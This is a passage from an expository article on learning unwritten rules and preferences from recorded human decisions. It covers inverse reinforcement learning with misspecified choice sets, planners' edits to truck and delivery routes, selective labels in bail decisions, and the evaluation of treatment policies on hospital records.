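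*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) does not assume that the analyst knows the reward, an assumption it calls restrictive, or that all the demonstrators are alike. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates what each group cares about, and looks for constraints that hold for everyone. This makes sense if people have different tastes but face the same rules. The method should have more trouble with a dislike that everyone shares, because that would look the same as a rule.

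Demonstrations in several environments can also help, as they did for rewards in Amin and Singh's mazes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations from each available environment, then choose the environment they expect to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed in their experiments. The haulier could do the same by asking its best driver to plan routes for a few well-chosen road closures, which would be much cheaper than recording another year of ordinary trips.

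### When the model is wrong about the options

Constraint inference starts with an assumption about what people want and works out their options. Most reward learning does the reverse, so a wrong assumption about people's options distorts the estimate of what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) tested how large this distortion is. In one of its examples, a shopper notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper bag next to it, which has more peanuts, will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging and high prices.

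The main experiment used four 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. The reward depended on contact with lava, the time taken and whether the route reached the goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The robot then estimated the person's reward twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one, and planned a route from each estimate. Regret is how much worse the second route is under the true reward. It can be negative, because assuming the wrong choice set sometimes leads to a better route by luck.

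The researchers sorted the errors into five classes of 24 cases each. The "best route" in the table is the best one in either the person's set or the robot's version of it.

| Class | Could the person choose the best route? | Error in the robot's version of the choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
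| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so at least half of the errors did little or no harm. The average for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad routes and picked the least bad, but the robot's choice set contained that route and several better ones. The person therefore seemed to have chosen the worst route available, and the robot inferred that they liked lava and long journeys.

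Freedman and colleagues also constructed an example of a more realistic mistake. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to assume that a goal is where you finish. The robot treated the goal as one feature among others, so it assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava completely but ended somewhere else. The person's demonstration was long and went through lava. That one extra route was enough to make the robot's estimate of the reward badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666.

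The paper also proves that the error is neutral on average if the person would choose the same thing from either choice set and if swapping the two sets gives an equally likely case. Each case where the error hurts is then matched by an equally likely one where it helps by the same amount, which is why the averages for A1 and A2 are 0.04 and −0.04.

Neither condition is likely to hold for a decision log. Analysts usually assume that every feasible option was available, so their mistakes tend to add options and rarely omit them. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set to make the disastrous B3 cases less likely. But if the council bars a lorry from the bridge and the bridge would have been its best route, the larger set leads to B2, where the average regret was 0.228. The first condition also fails, because the driver would have taken the bridge if it had been open.

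## Learning unwritten rules from transport planners and drivers

Many transport planners start with a plan that software proposes and change it before the trucks leave. If the firm keeps both versions, its records include at least one option the planner saw and rejected, which ordinary decision logs lack.

Analysts often study such records with inverse optimisation, which looks for costs or constraints that would make the recorded plans the best available, or nearly so. According to Gupta and Zhang's *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022), Burton and Toint introduced the idea in 1992 to work out the costs of links in a network from its shortest paths. Gupta and Zhang add that most later studies take the constraints as known and estimate only the costs.

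### One correction, several explanations

Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give a small example. A manufacturer makes $x$ motors and assembles $y$ machines. Its software maximises $2x + 5y$, subject to a production limit, $2x + 3y \le 10$, and a handling limit, $x + y \le 4$. The software proposes three machines and no motors, for a value of 15. The planner changes this to two of each, for a value of 14, because every machine needs a motor, a constraint missing from the software.

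Suppose an analyst trusts the constraints but doubts the value of a motor, $a$. The analyst can measure how far the planner's choice falls short of the best plan:

$$\Delta(a) = \max_{x,y}\,(ax + 5y) - (2a + 5 \cdot 2)$$

The maximum is over all plans that meet the two limits. At $a = 2$ the gap is 1, and it is zero for any $a$ from 2.5 to 5. Holani and colleagues minimise the sum of these gaps over all recorded decisions. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that the predicted decisions match the recorded ones. In their simulated staff rota, the average gap was 0.11%, but the predicted rotas differed from the planner's by 5.54%.

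Either a higher value for motors or a limit of two machines would therefore explain the correction. The two explanations lead to different plans if the factory doubles both its production and handling limits.

| Explanation | Original limits | Doubled limits |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine needs a motor | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 4 machines |
| At most two machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 6 motors, 2 machines |
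| A motor is worth 3, not 2 | 2 motors, 2 machines | 1 motor, 6 machines |

Under the true rule, the second plan wastes capacity and the third leaves five machines without motors.

### Turning planners' edits into a penalty

Hewitt and Frejinger (2020), in *Data-driven optimization model customization*, proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to state the missing rule. The analyst trains a model on pairs of proposed and executed plans to predict whether each possible move will appear in the executed plan. A move might be a particular truck driving from a forest to a mill on Tuesday morning. The analyst then adds a penalty to the optimiser's objective:

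$$\min_x \; \sum_\alpha c_\alpha x_\alpha + \lambda \sum_\alpha |x_\alpha - \hat{x}_\alpha|$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is 1 if the plan includes move $\alpha$ and 0 if not, $c_\alpha$ is the move's cost, and $\hat{x}_\alpha$ is the prediction, between 0 and 1. The original constraints still apply. If the prediction for a move is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 200, including the move adds a penalty of 180 and leaving it out adds 20, so the optimiser includes it only if doing so saves more than 160 elsewhere.

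Hewitt and Frejinger used linear regression for the predictions. *Learning and modeling implicit constraints in optimization models through decision trees* (Bayani, Adulyasak and Rousseau, 2024) instead used decision trees, which can represent if-then rules. The trees generally did better than linear regression on simulated packing problems and nurse rotas.

The penalty lets the model break any rule for a large enough gain, even a rule the planner would never break. Holani and colleagues' method treats rules similarly. In one of their simulations, a planner never let a factory make more than five products. From 500 plans, the method learned to give this limit a large weight at all three factories, and it predicted new plans accurately. But based on the fitted numbers, the model would break the limit if a sixth product raised a factory's return by roughly 4 to 6 units, on a scale where the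 maximum is 30. When the researchers left out the candidate rules, the method gave equal weight to all three available goals, although the simulated planner pursued only one.

### The log-truck study

Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, applied the penalty method to a Canadian forestry firm. About 110 trucks carry wood from more than 900 forest blocks to 50 mills. The researchers took 192 weekly planning problems from four years of operations and compared three predictors:

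- Linear regression predicts each move from a weighted sum of the moves in the plan.
- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the plan and uses a different regression depending on the answers.
- A graph neural network represents each move as a list of numbers, updates it twice using the lists of moves that share an endpoint with it, and converts the result into a probability.

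They also tested a combination that uses, for each move, whichever prediction is furthest from 0.5.

The study simulated the planners' edits because the firm's planners don't always log their changes, and the executed plans mix standing rules with one-off responses to breakdowns and closed roads. After discussions with the planners, the researchers wrote five rules and changed the optimiser's plans to follow them, keeping the new plans close to the originals. The planners confirmed that the results were realistic. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can learn rules that the researchers chose, on real road networks with real demand.

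Every method produced plans that followed the hidden rules in all the test weeks. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain that this is little evidence of how good the predictors are, because with a large enough penalty any predictor better than chance leads to full compliance. The more informative measure is how much more the plan cost than one made with the true rule.

| Hidden rule | Linear regression | Decision tree | Graph network | Combination |
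|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain trucks may not visit one block | 0.63% | 0.68% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| One home base may not send trucks to certain blocks | 0.61% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.15% |
| Certain trucks may not visit two groups of blocks on the same day | 3.39% | 4.11% | 3.39% | 1.33% |
| Certain mills take no deliveries after a set time | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Only one of two groups of mills may receive morning deliveries | 0.43% | 0.77% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
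| All five rules | 2.44% | 1.82% | 2.34% | 1.64% |

The combination was at least as good as any single predictor in every row. This isn't guaranteed, since a predictor can be confident and wrong. (The paper offers a proof that the combination can't do worse, but the proof seems to overlook that the best predictor overall may not be the most confident one for every move.)

Low extra cost is good evidence that the plans were efficient in the test weeks, from October 2024 to January 2025. It is weaker evidence that the models had learned the rules, because a model could also have discouraged many permitted moves that would have saved little in those weeks. Some of those moves might become valuable if a mill closed.

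### Never needed or not allowed

The training target makes such mistakes likely. Abdellaoui and colleagues define a move as feasible if it appears in executed plans and infeasible otherwise. But a plan uses very few of the possible moves. One test week had 70 trucks, five days and 26,372 links between places and times, which gives about 9 million combinations. Even if every truck made a move in each of the day's 20 time slots, the plan would contain fewer than 0.1% of them. Nearly all the others would be absent even without a hidden rule.

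Suppose two moves never appear in 150 weeks of executed plans. The software proposed the first one three times, and the planner deleted it each time. If planners keep 90% of the permitted moves that the software proposes, and their decisions are independent, the chance of three deletions for a permitted move is $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000. The deletions are therefore 1,000 times as likely if the move is banned.

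The software never proposed the second move, because the block is far from the mill. If planners would add such a move themselves in only one week out of 1,000 when it is allowed, then 150 weeks without it are only 1.16 times as likely if the move is banned as if it is allowed, which is almost no evidence of a ban. Yet both moves get the same label, 0. The predictors receive the original proposal as an input, so they could in principle treat the two cases differently, but training rewards them for predicting 0 in both.

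An optimiser's proposal is informative because the optimiser has already found that the move would be useful, given the costs it knows about. The purposeful routes in the Manhattan taxi study came with no such proposals, so a turn missing from them could just have been slow. *How To Not Drive* (2021) partly solves this problem. It uses a program to plan the best manoeuvre for a car from a known reward, then labels the planned action as constrained if human drivers rarely take it. This excludes manoeuvres that nobody would want. But the drivers never saw the program's suggestion, so they may not have considered it.

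Rejections are ambiguous too. If a planner bars a truck from one block, a second truck has to collect the wood there, and the second truck's original trip may disappear from the plan even though it was allowed. A planner may also delete a trip because a road is flooded that week, a driver dislikes the route, or the planner is wrong about a mill's opening hours. Repeated deletions under different conditions would help rule out the flood, but not the driver's dislike or the planner's mistake.

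### Learning from rejected plans

Bouscary and colleagues use the rejected plan directly, looking for a corrected model in which the planner's plan is best or nearly best and the software's original plan is worse by some margin. A language model suggests missing rules, costs or variables that are plausible given what the variables represent. An optimiser then fits the numbers and checks the suggestions against the record.

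They tested this on 38 faulty models whose correct versions they knew, with 128 corrections for each. They counted the correct model as recovered if the plans were feasible and within 1% of the best value in all 256 new cases. With the strongest language model, GPT-5.6-sol, their system succeeded in at least one of five runs for 30 of the 38 faults, and in 64% of all runs. The language model alone succeeded for 23 faults and in 47% of runs.

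The methods of Hewitt and Frejinger and of Bayani and colleagues recovered none of the 38 faults. Their plans were feasible in only 57% of new cases, and raising the penalty made the plans much too expensive before it made them feasible. In the log-truck study, by contrast, compliance was complete. Some of the difference is probably because the log-truck rules all restricted which trips trucks could make, whereas many of the 38 faults involved missing costs or variables.

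Even with rejected plans, the system sometimes fitted the record without finding the rule. With a weaker language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fitted every training correction in 57% of runs but recovered the correct model in only 45%. In at least 12% of runs, therefore, it found a model that fitted all the corrections but failed on new cases.

The language model contributes knowledge that the record lacks, such as the fact that machines contain motors. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this kind of outside assumption is necessary. This knowledge should help most with rules that many firms share, and less with local ones, such as a landowner's wish to keep trucks off his road during the hunting season. The corrections in these tests were also cleaner than real ones, because they came from solving the correct model. When the researchers allowed the corrected plans to be up to 5% worse than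 the best plan, recovery fell by 4.8 percentage points.

### The Amazon routing challenge

The Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge of 2021 used routes that real delivery drivers had followed in several American cities. The data contain 6,112 routes for training and 3,072 for testing, with the stops on each route, the estimated travel times between them and details of the packages. Contestants had to predict the order in which the driver visited the stops. The score compares the driver's route $A$ with the predicted route $B$:

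$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{SD(A,B) \times ERP_{\text{norm}}(A,B)}{ERP_e(A,B)}$$

$SD$ measures how much the order of stops differs between the two routes. The rest of the formula is the average normalised travel time per edit when turning one route into the other. A perfect match scores zero, so a model that found a faster route than the driver's would score worse than one that copied the driver.

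Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones with codes such as P-12.3C. Drivers tended to finish one group of related zones before starting another, rather than just minimising travel time. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) reports that some contestants had noticed patterns in the zone order. It describes two levels of grouping, in which zones like P-12.3C and P-12.4C belong to the same area, P-12.C, and all areas starting with P-12 belong to the same region. The codes of successive zones also usually differ by a small step, most often one. Without these patterns, a general form of inverse optimisation would have ranked 11th against the 48 models in the final round. Adding the patterns improved its score significantly.

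*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) trained a model to predict the next zone from the preceding ones, without writing down rules for the zone order. It then used a standard route solver to order the stops within each zone. The paper describes its performance as comparable to that of the top three teams.

Holani and colleagues tested how much the grouping rules add to a model of travel costs. They started with distances between zones, then added rewards for staying in the same area or region, cost estimates for individual pairs of zones, or both.

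| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.0632 |
| Distance and area rule | 0.0593 |
| Distance, area and region rules | 0.0573 |
| Learned zone-to-zone costs, no rules | 0.0571 |
| Learned costs and both rules | 0.0533 |

The model with learned costs but no rules scored almost the same as the model with both rules but no learned costs. But routes predicted without the rules crossed between regions 24–32% more often than the drivers' routes, while those predicted with the rules crossed slightly less often. Two models can therefore be about equally close to the drivers' routes on average while implying different things about how drivers organise their work.

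### Limits, habits or preferences

The zone rules are probably not hard constraints, since a van can usually visit zones in almost any order. They could still reflect a practical difficulty that the travel times omit. For example, if warehouse staff load the van zone by zone, a driver who jumps between zones may have to search for parcels. The drivers may also be following an order that an app suggested, or they may find it easier to keep track of their progress one zone at a time. Holani and colleagues' model uses only zones and travel times, so its fit is not evidence for one of these explanations over the others.

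Of the second-level rules, the region rule fit best at 15 of 17 depots. This suggests a company-wide cause more than the tastes of individual drivers, though drivers everywhere might like tidy routes. The small steps between successive codes are also ambiguous, because drivers may follow the numbers or whoever numbered the zones may have followed a sensible driving order.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Amazon could change the loading order on randomly chosen routes while leaving the suggested route and the zone codes alone. If drivers changed their order to match, loading would be part of the reason. Amazon could also separately change the suggested order, or relabel the zones without moving any addresses. Timing how long drivers take to find parcels after leaving a zone early would show whether crossing back and forth slows them down. If it doesn't, and drivers keep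 to the zones whatever the app suggests and however staff load the van, habit or preference is the more likely explanation.

### Agreement with planners and feasibility in use

None of these studies reports what happened when someone carried out the model's plans.

| Study | Who made the recorded decisions | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bayani and colleagues | Simulated planners | Compliance with known rules, and extra cost |
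| Abdellaoui and colleagues | An optimiser with the researchers' rules | Compliance with known rules, and extra cost |
| Bouscary and colleagues | An optimiser with the correct model | Feasibility and value under the correct model |
| Holani and colleagues, rotas and factories | Simulated planners | Similarity to the planners' decisions |
| Holani and colleagues, Amazon | Real drivers | Similarity to the drivers' routes |

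Hewitt and Frejinger's tests were also synthetic or small, according to Abdellaoui and colleagues. The studies with known rules can test feasibility only against rules the researchers wrote down. The Amazon score measures agreement with drivers, whether or not they had good reasons for what they did.

The log-truck study is the closest to practical use. The firm's planners reviewed the model's plans and judged them acceptable, and the researchers are preparing a pilot. The planners have been spending one to two hours a day adjusting the software's plans. The researchers expect the new method to reduce this time, but they don't report a measured saving. If the pilot saves the planners time, that will show that the model's plans match their judgment more often. To find out whether the planners' rules are necessary, the firm would have to try some of the trips its planners normally delete, where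 that is safe, and record what happens.

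## Courts and hospitals, where the outcomes of rejected options are missing

Courts and hospitals can't experiment as freely as a forestry firm. A court can't release someone it considers dangerous just to find out what happens, and a hospital can't withhold intensive care from patients it expects to die without it.

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether he came back for trial and whether the police arrested him again. If the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and here earlier human decisions determine which labels exist.

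*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem as a difference between two probabilities. A court wants to know $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance that a person with recorded characteristics $X$ will reoffend. A model trained on released defendants estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, where $D=1$ means a judge released the person.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. The judge detains the 50 who seem agitated in court, and the log has no column for agitation. Of the 50 she releases, 10% reoffend. If she had released the other 50, 60% of them would have reoffended. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for all 100, but the true rate if all were released is 35%. If the court tests the model on other released defendants, the 10% prediction will look right. But if the court then releases everyone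 with a predicted risk below 20%, 35 of these 100 people will reoffend instead of 5. The model also makes the judge look arbitrary, because she seems to have jailed half of a low-risk group for no reason.

An analyst who assumes nothing about the detained people can say only that between 0% and 100% of them would have reoffended if released. The range narrows if the analyst assumes a limit on how much riskier they were than released people with the same record.

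| Assumption about the 50 detained people | Their reoffending rate | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As risky as those released | 10% | 10% |
| Between equally and twice as risky | 10–20% | 10–15% |
| Between equally and six times as risky | 10–60% | 10–35% |
| None | 0–100% | 5–55% |

Repeating a calculation under different caps is a form of sensitivity analysis. It shows how strong an assumption a conclusion needs, but not which row is true. If a proposed release rule looks better than the judge only in the first row, the case for it depends on the judge having noticed nothing useful in court.

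Applying a model's predictions for released people to everyone requires the assumption in the first row. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by adopting an assumption of this kind and a second one, strict overlap, which here means that every type of defendant has at least some minimum chance of release. When judges see information that isn't in the log, the paper can report only ranges.

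The law can rule out overlap. *Learning under selective labels* mentions that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release if the police arrested them for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more people than others, and if chance decides which judge hears a case, these differences work somewhat like an experiment. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses them to study bail in New York City. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the records, which cover almost 1.5 million arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on whether to release the defendant. Within the same courtroom and shift, defendants were assigned to judges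 almost at random, and Rambachan and Ludwig checked this by testing whether lenient judges got different kinds of defendants.

Comparing a strict judge with a lenient one can avoid the need to guess at missing outcomes. Suppose a strict judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants, of whom 12 fail to appear in court. A lenient judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 90, of whom 15 fail to appear. A model then picks the ten of those 90 with the highest predicted risk, using only what the log contained at the time of the hearing. If six of the ten failed to appear, the remaining 80 include nine failures. The lenient judge and the model together would jail 20 people, the same number as the strict judge, with 25% fewer failures to appear.

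We know all the outcomes in this calculation because the lenient judge released everyone the model chose from, so it can test only the effect of jailing more people than that judge did. A rule that ranks all defendants would release some people whom even lenient judges jailed, so estimating its effects also requires assumptions about outcomes nobody saw.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, using a model's ranking of defendants could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These effects are large, but they are upper limits from simulated decisions about past defendants.

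Random assignment can also limit what the missing outcomes could have been. Let $d$ be the share of a judge's defendants who are in jail awaiting trial, and $f$ the share who go free and then fail to appear. Use the subscript $L$ for a lenient judge and $S$ for a strict one. In the lenient judge's courtroom, the share of people who would fail to appear if released is at least $f_L$. It is at most $f_L + d_L$, which would be the case if everyone in jail would have failed to appear. The strict judge's defendants are similar, so the same limits apply to them. Subtracting the failures we saw and dividing by the share she jailed gives

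$$\frac{f_L - f_S}{d_S} \;\le\; \text{failure rate among those she jailed} \;\le\; \frac{f_L + d_L - f_S}{d_S}$$

Suppose the lenient judge jails 10% of defendants, and 18% of all defendants are released and fail to appear. For the strict judge, these figures are 40% and 9%. Between 22.5% and 47.5% of the people she jailed would have failed to appear if released. Of those she did release, 15% failed to appear, so she jailed riskier people on average even if the true figure for the jailed group is 22.5%.

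This calculation requires that the two judges' defendants are alike on average, and that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released them. If the lenient judge also arranged reminders about court dates, for example, the limits could be wrong. The judges don't have to agree about who is risky. The range narrows as the most lenient judge jails fewer defendants, and if that judge jailed nobody, the upper and lower limits would be the same.

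### When a release decision counts as a mistake

A model that reduces crime in a simulation doesn't necessarily show that the judge made an error, because she may have had other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this problem, noting that judges might care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when the recorded data can show that a judge misjudged the risk, even though we don't know exactly what she wanted or what else she noticed.

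A judge might release people whose risk of failing to appear is below some threshold and jail the rest. The threshold depends on how bad she thinks it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who doesn't come back. She assesses the risk from recorded characteristics and whatever she notices in court. If her beliefs are accurate, any group of people she released must have an average risk at or below the threshold, and any group she jailed must have an average risk at or above it.

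A 2022 draft of the paper, Rambachan (2022), turns this into a test. Divide the recorded characteristics into $x_0$, which may affect the judge's threshold, and $x_1$, which may affect only her estimate of the risk. Her decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs exactly when, for every value of $x_0$,

$$\max_{x_1} \mu_1(x_0, x_1) \;\le\; \min_{x_1} \bar\mu_0(x_0, x_1)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the failure rate among the people she released, and $\bar\mu_0$ is the highest failure rate that the people she jailed could have had, given the limits on the missing outcomes. The maximum covers groups in which she released somebody, and the minimum covers groups in which she jailed somebody.

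The judge who jailed agitated defendants passes an equivalent test for reoffending, because any threshold between 10% and 60% explains her decisions. A different judge might release young defendants with long records, 40% of whom fail to appear, and jail young defendants with clean records, at most 25% of whom would have failed to appear. If she applies the same threshold to all young defendants, no threshold explains her decisions. She would have done better by jailing more of the first group and fewer of the second.

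The test has no force without two assumptions. If every recorded characteristic can affect the threshold, each group of defendants can have its own, and almost any pattern of decisions fits. If the missing outcomes can take any value, everyone in jail might have been certain to abscond. (*Revealed Information* (2024) approaches bail decisions from the other side, and works out which combinations of preferences and prior beliefs could have produced them.)

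Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had 243,118 between them. Even reducing each recorded characteristic to a yes or no would have left 134,062 groups of defendants, with about four cases each. The researchers therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released, and used its predictions to sort defendants into ten bands of risk. In most of the tests, they used differences in leniency between judges to set limits on the missing outcomes.

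| Characteristics that may affect the threshold | Judges who failed the test | After correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

Without the correction, about one of the 25 judges could fail by chance at the usual 5% level. The conclusion that at least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes comes from the lowest figure in the last column. Rambachan and Ludwig also replaced the limits from lenient judges with caps on how much riskier jailed defendants could be than released ones. A large fraction of judges still failed under caps ranging from no difference to ten times the risk, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on the comparison between judges.

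Each judge's largest violations were in the two lowest or two highest bands of risk. Every judge passed when only the middle bands were tested. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, judges treated very risky and very safe defendants more alike than the outcomes justified.

### Mistakes, unrecorded goals and unrecorded rules

A judge can also fail the test because the analyst is wrong about what may affect the judge's threshold. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data omit. A defendant who is the only carer for two small children may be more likely to miss a court date, but the judge may also be more reluctant to jail her. The judge would then release some high-risk people deliberately, and the test could count this as a mistake about their risk.

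A legal constraint can have a similar effect. If the law bars release for a certain charge, low-risk people with that charge stay in jail whatever the judge believes about them. Unless the analyst lets the charge affect the threshold, the judge appears to have overestimated their risk. The version of the test with race and felony charges addresses part of this problem, but not rules that depend on something the log omits. A failed test is therefore good evidence that a simple account of the judge is wrong, but somewhat weaker evidence that the judge misjudged risk.

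Judges may also care about their own reputations. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this to mean that judges have less to fear from releasing someone who turns out to be violent if an algorithm recommended the release. A model trained on decisions made without the recommendations would have encoded some of that fear as if it were information about defendants.

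These distinctions affect what a court should automate. In the 2022 draft, Rambachan simulated a rule that replaced judges only for the kinds of defendants about whom they made mistakes. Rambachan measured results by a weighted average of the failure rate among released defendants and the share of defendants in jail, and reported the worst case because the missing outcomes can only be bounded. The rule did at least as well as the judges, and in some cases improved the worst-case result by 20%. Replacing the judges completely was better at some weights and worse at others, where the worst-case result was up to 25% worse.

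This is less favourable to automation than Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates. Rambachan explains that comparing one model with all the judges together requires stronger assumptions, including that every judge has the same preferences and the same extra information. His judge-by-judge analysis drops those assumptions but gives less precise answers. In 2019 New York changed the conditions under which judges may set bail, so neither study shows how well these rules would work there now.

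### Randomising the advice

A court can more easily randomise whether a judge sees a risk score than whether a defendant goes to jail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) evaluates a Wisconsin experiment that randomised whether judges saw a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. Judges went against the score's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and where they disagreed, the recommendation tended to be harsher. That alone doesn't show who was right, because when a judge demands cash bail, nobody sees what the defendant would have done with a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

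The experiment can still show whether the score changes the number of errors. Suppose judges jail 30 of 100 defendants without the score and 28 of 100 with it, and ten released defendants in each group fail to appear. Because the groups are alike on average, each contains about the same unknown number, $N$, of people who would fail to appear if released. In both groups, the judges jailed $N - 10$ of them. The number of people jailed needlessly is therefore $30 - (N - 10)$ without the score and $28 - (N - 10)$ with it. $N$ cancels when we subtract these, so about two fewer people are jailed needlessly with the score.

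No group in the Wisconsin experiment had its cases decided using the score alone. This makes full automation harder to evaluate, because following the score would mean releasing some people from whom judges demanded cash.

### Why asthma looked protective

Hospital records often contain an outcome for every patient, but only under the treatment that patient received. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts a well-known case from a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, in which a program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as high-risk and probably admitted most of them immediately, some directly to intensive care. Asthmatics may also notice breathing problems earlier and seek help sooner.

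Suppose a hospital puts asthmatics in intensive care, where 5% of them die, and other patients on an ordinary ward, where 10% die. On the ward, 25% of the asthmatics would die. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatics and 10% for the others is accurate as long as the hospital keeps treating asthmatics this way. If the hospital uses the model to decide who needs intensive care, it will move the asthmatics to the ward, and their death rate will rise to 25%.

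Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher who worked on the project, has said that whether a model is correct depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he says a pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. That model had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk.

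The patients' records contained no explicit rule such as "admit asthmatics urgently", so the model learned the rule's effect as though it were a fact about asthma. Caruana (2017) says that collecting data to correct this would be unethical, because doctors would have to give some asthmatics less care. The team found the problem because the program produced readable rules and a doctor could recognise this one as dangerous. Caruana says a neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern, and might have learned other bad ones that nobody had spotted. The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team considered them too risky for real patients.

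### Testing a new sepsis treatment on old records

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, poses a harder problem because doctors keep adjusting the treatment. They may give fluids, see how the patient responds and decide again. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to look for better treatment policies in hospital records, but it is hard to check whether these policies would help.

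The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* describes a policy for giving fluids, developed by Su and colleagues. Patients who received close to the recommended amount had the lowest mortality, but a useless policy can produce the same pattern. Suppose mildly ill patients get one litre and 5% of them die, while severely ill patients get three litres and 30% die, and the amount of fluid makes no difference to anyone. If a policy recommends one litre for everybody, mortality will be 5% among patients who received the recommended amount and 30% among those who received two litres more. Adjusting for severity would help to the extent that the records reflect it.

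The editorial concludes that the policy's clinical usefulness is still limited because nobody has tested it on new patients as they arrive. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reaches a similar conclusion about its own steroid policy for sepsis patients. In test data from an Amsterdam database, the policy was associated with lower mortality than the doctors' decisions. But the researchers had split one set of patients at random into training, evaluation and test groups. Any unrecorded reason for giving steroids would affect all three groups alike, so success on the test group can't rule out its influence. The paper calls for validation on other data before any bedside trial.

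### How rare treatments lead to enormous weights

A common way to evaluate a new policy on old records is importance weighting, which counts patients more heavily if they received treatments that the new policy favours. Let $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ be the probability that doctors chose treatment $a$ for a patient in state $s$, let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability under the new policy, and let $r(s,a)$ be the average outcome. For a single decision, the new policy's expected result is

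$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, r(s,a)$$

The right side is an average over what the doctors did, with each outcome multiplied by the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$, so the analyst can estimate this average from the records. For a series of decisions, the analyst multiplies the ratios together.

Suppose the new policy always gives a treatment that doctors give in 2% of such cases. A patient who received it gets a weight of $1/0.02 = 50$, and everyone else gets zero. A patient who received it at all three of three such decisions gets a weight of $50^3 = 125{,}000$. The table shows the effect on a log of 20,000 patients.

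| Decisions | Weight of a matching patient | Expected number of matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 8 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.16 |

With three decisions, there is about an 85% chance that no patient in the log matches, and the estimated survival rate is then zero. If one patient matches and survives, the estimate is $125{,}000/20{,}000$, or 625%. The method gives the right answer on average over many hypothetical logs, but the hospital has only one. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but with only one match, the estimate depends entirely on whether that patient lived.

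In practice, poor coverage means that a log of 20,000 patients may contain almost no evidence about a policy that differs from normal practice several times in a row. If doctors never give a treatment that the policy recommends, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and even an unlimited log contains no evidence about the treatment's effects. Policies that stay close to what doctors already do keep the weights small, but they leave less room for improvement.

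Weighting also can't correct for information that the log omits. Based on the log alone, each of the 100 defendants in the earlier example had a 50% chance of release, so each released person gets a weight of two. The estimate for releasing everyone is still 10%, while the true figure is 35%.

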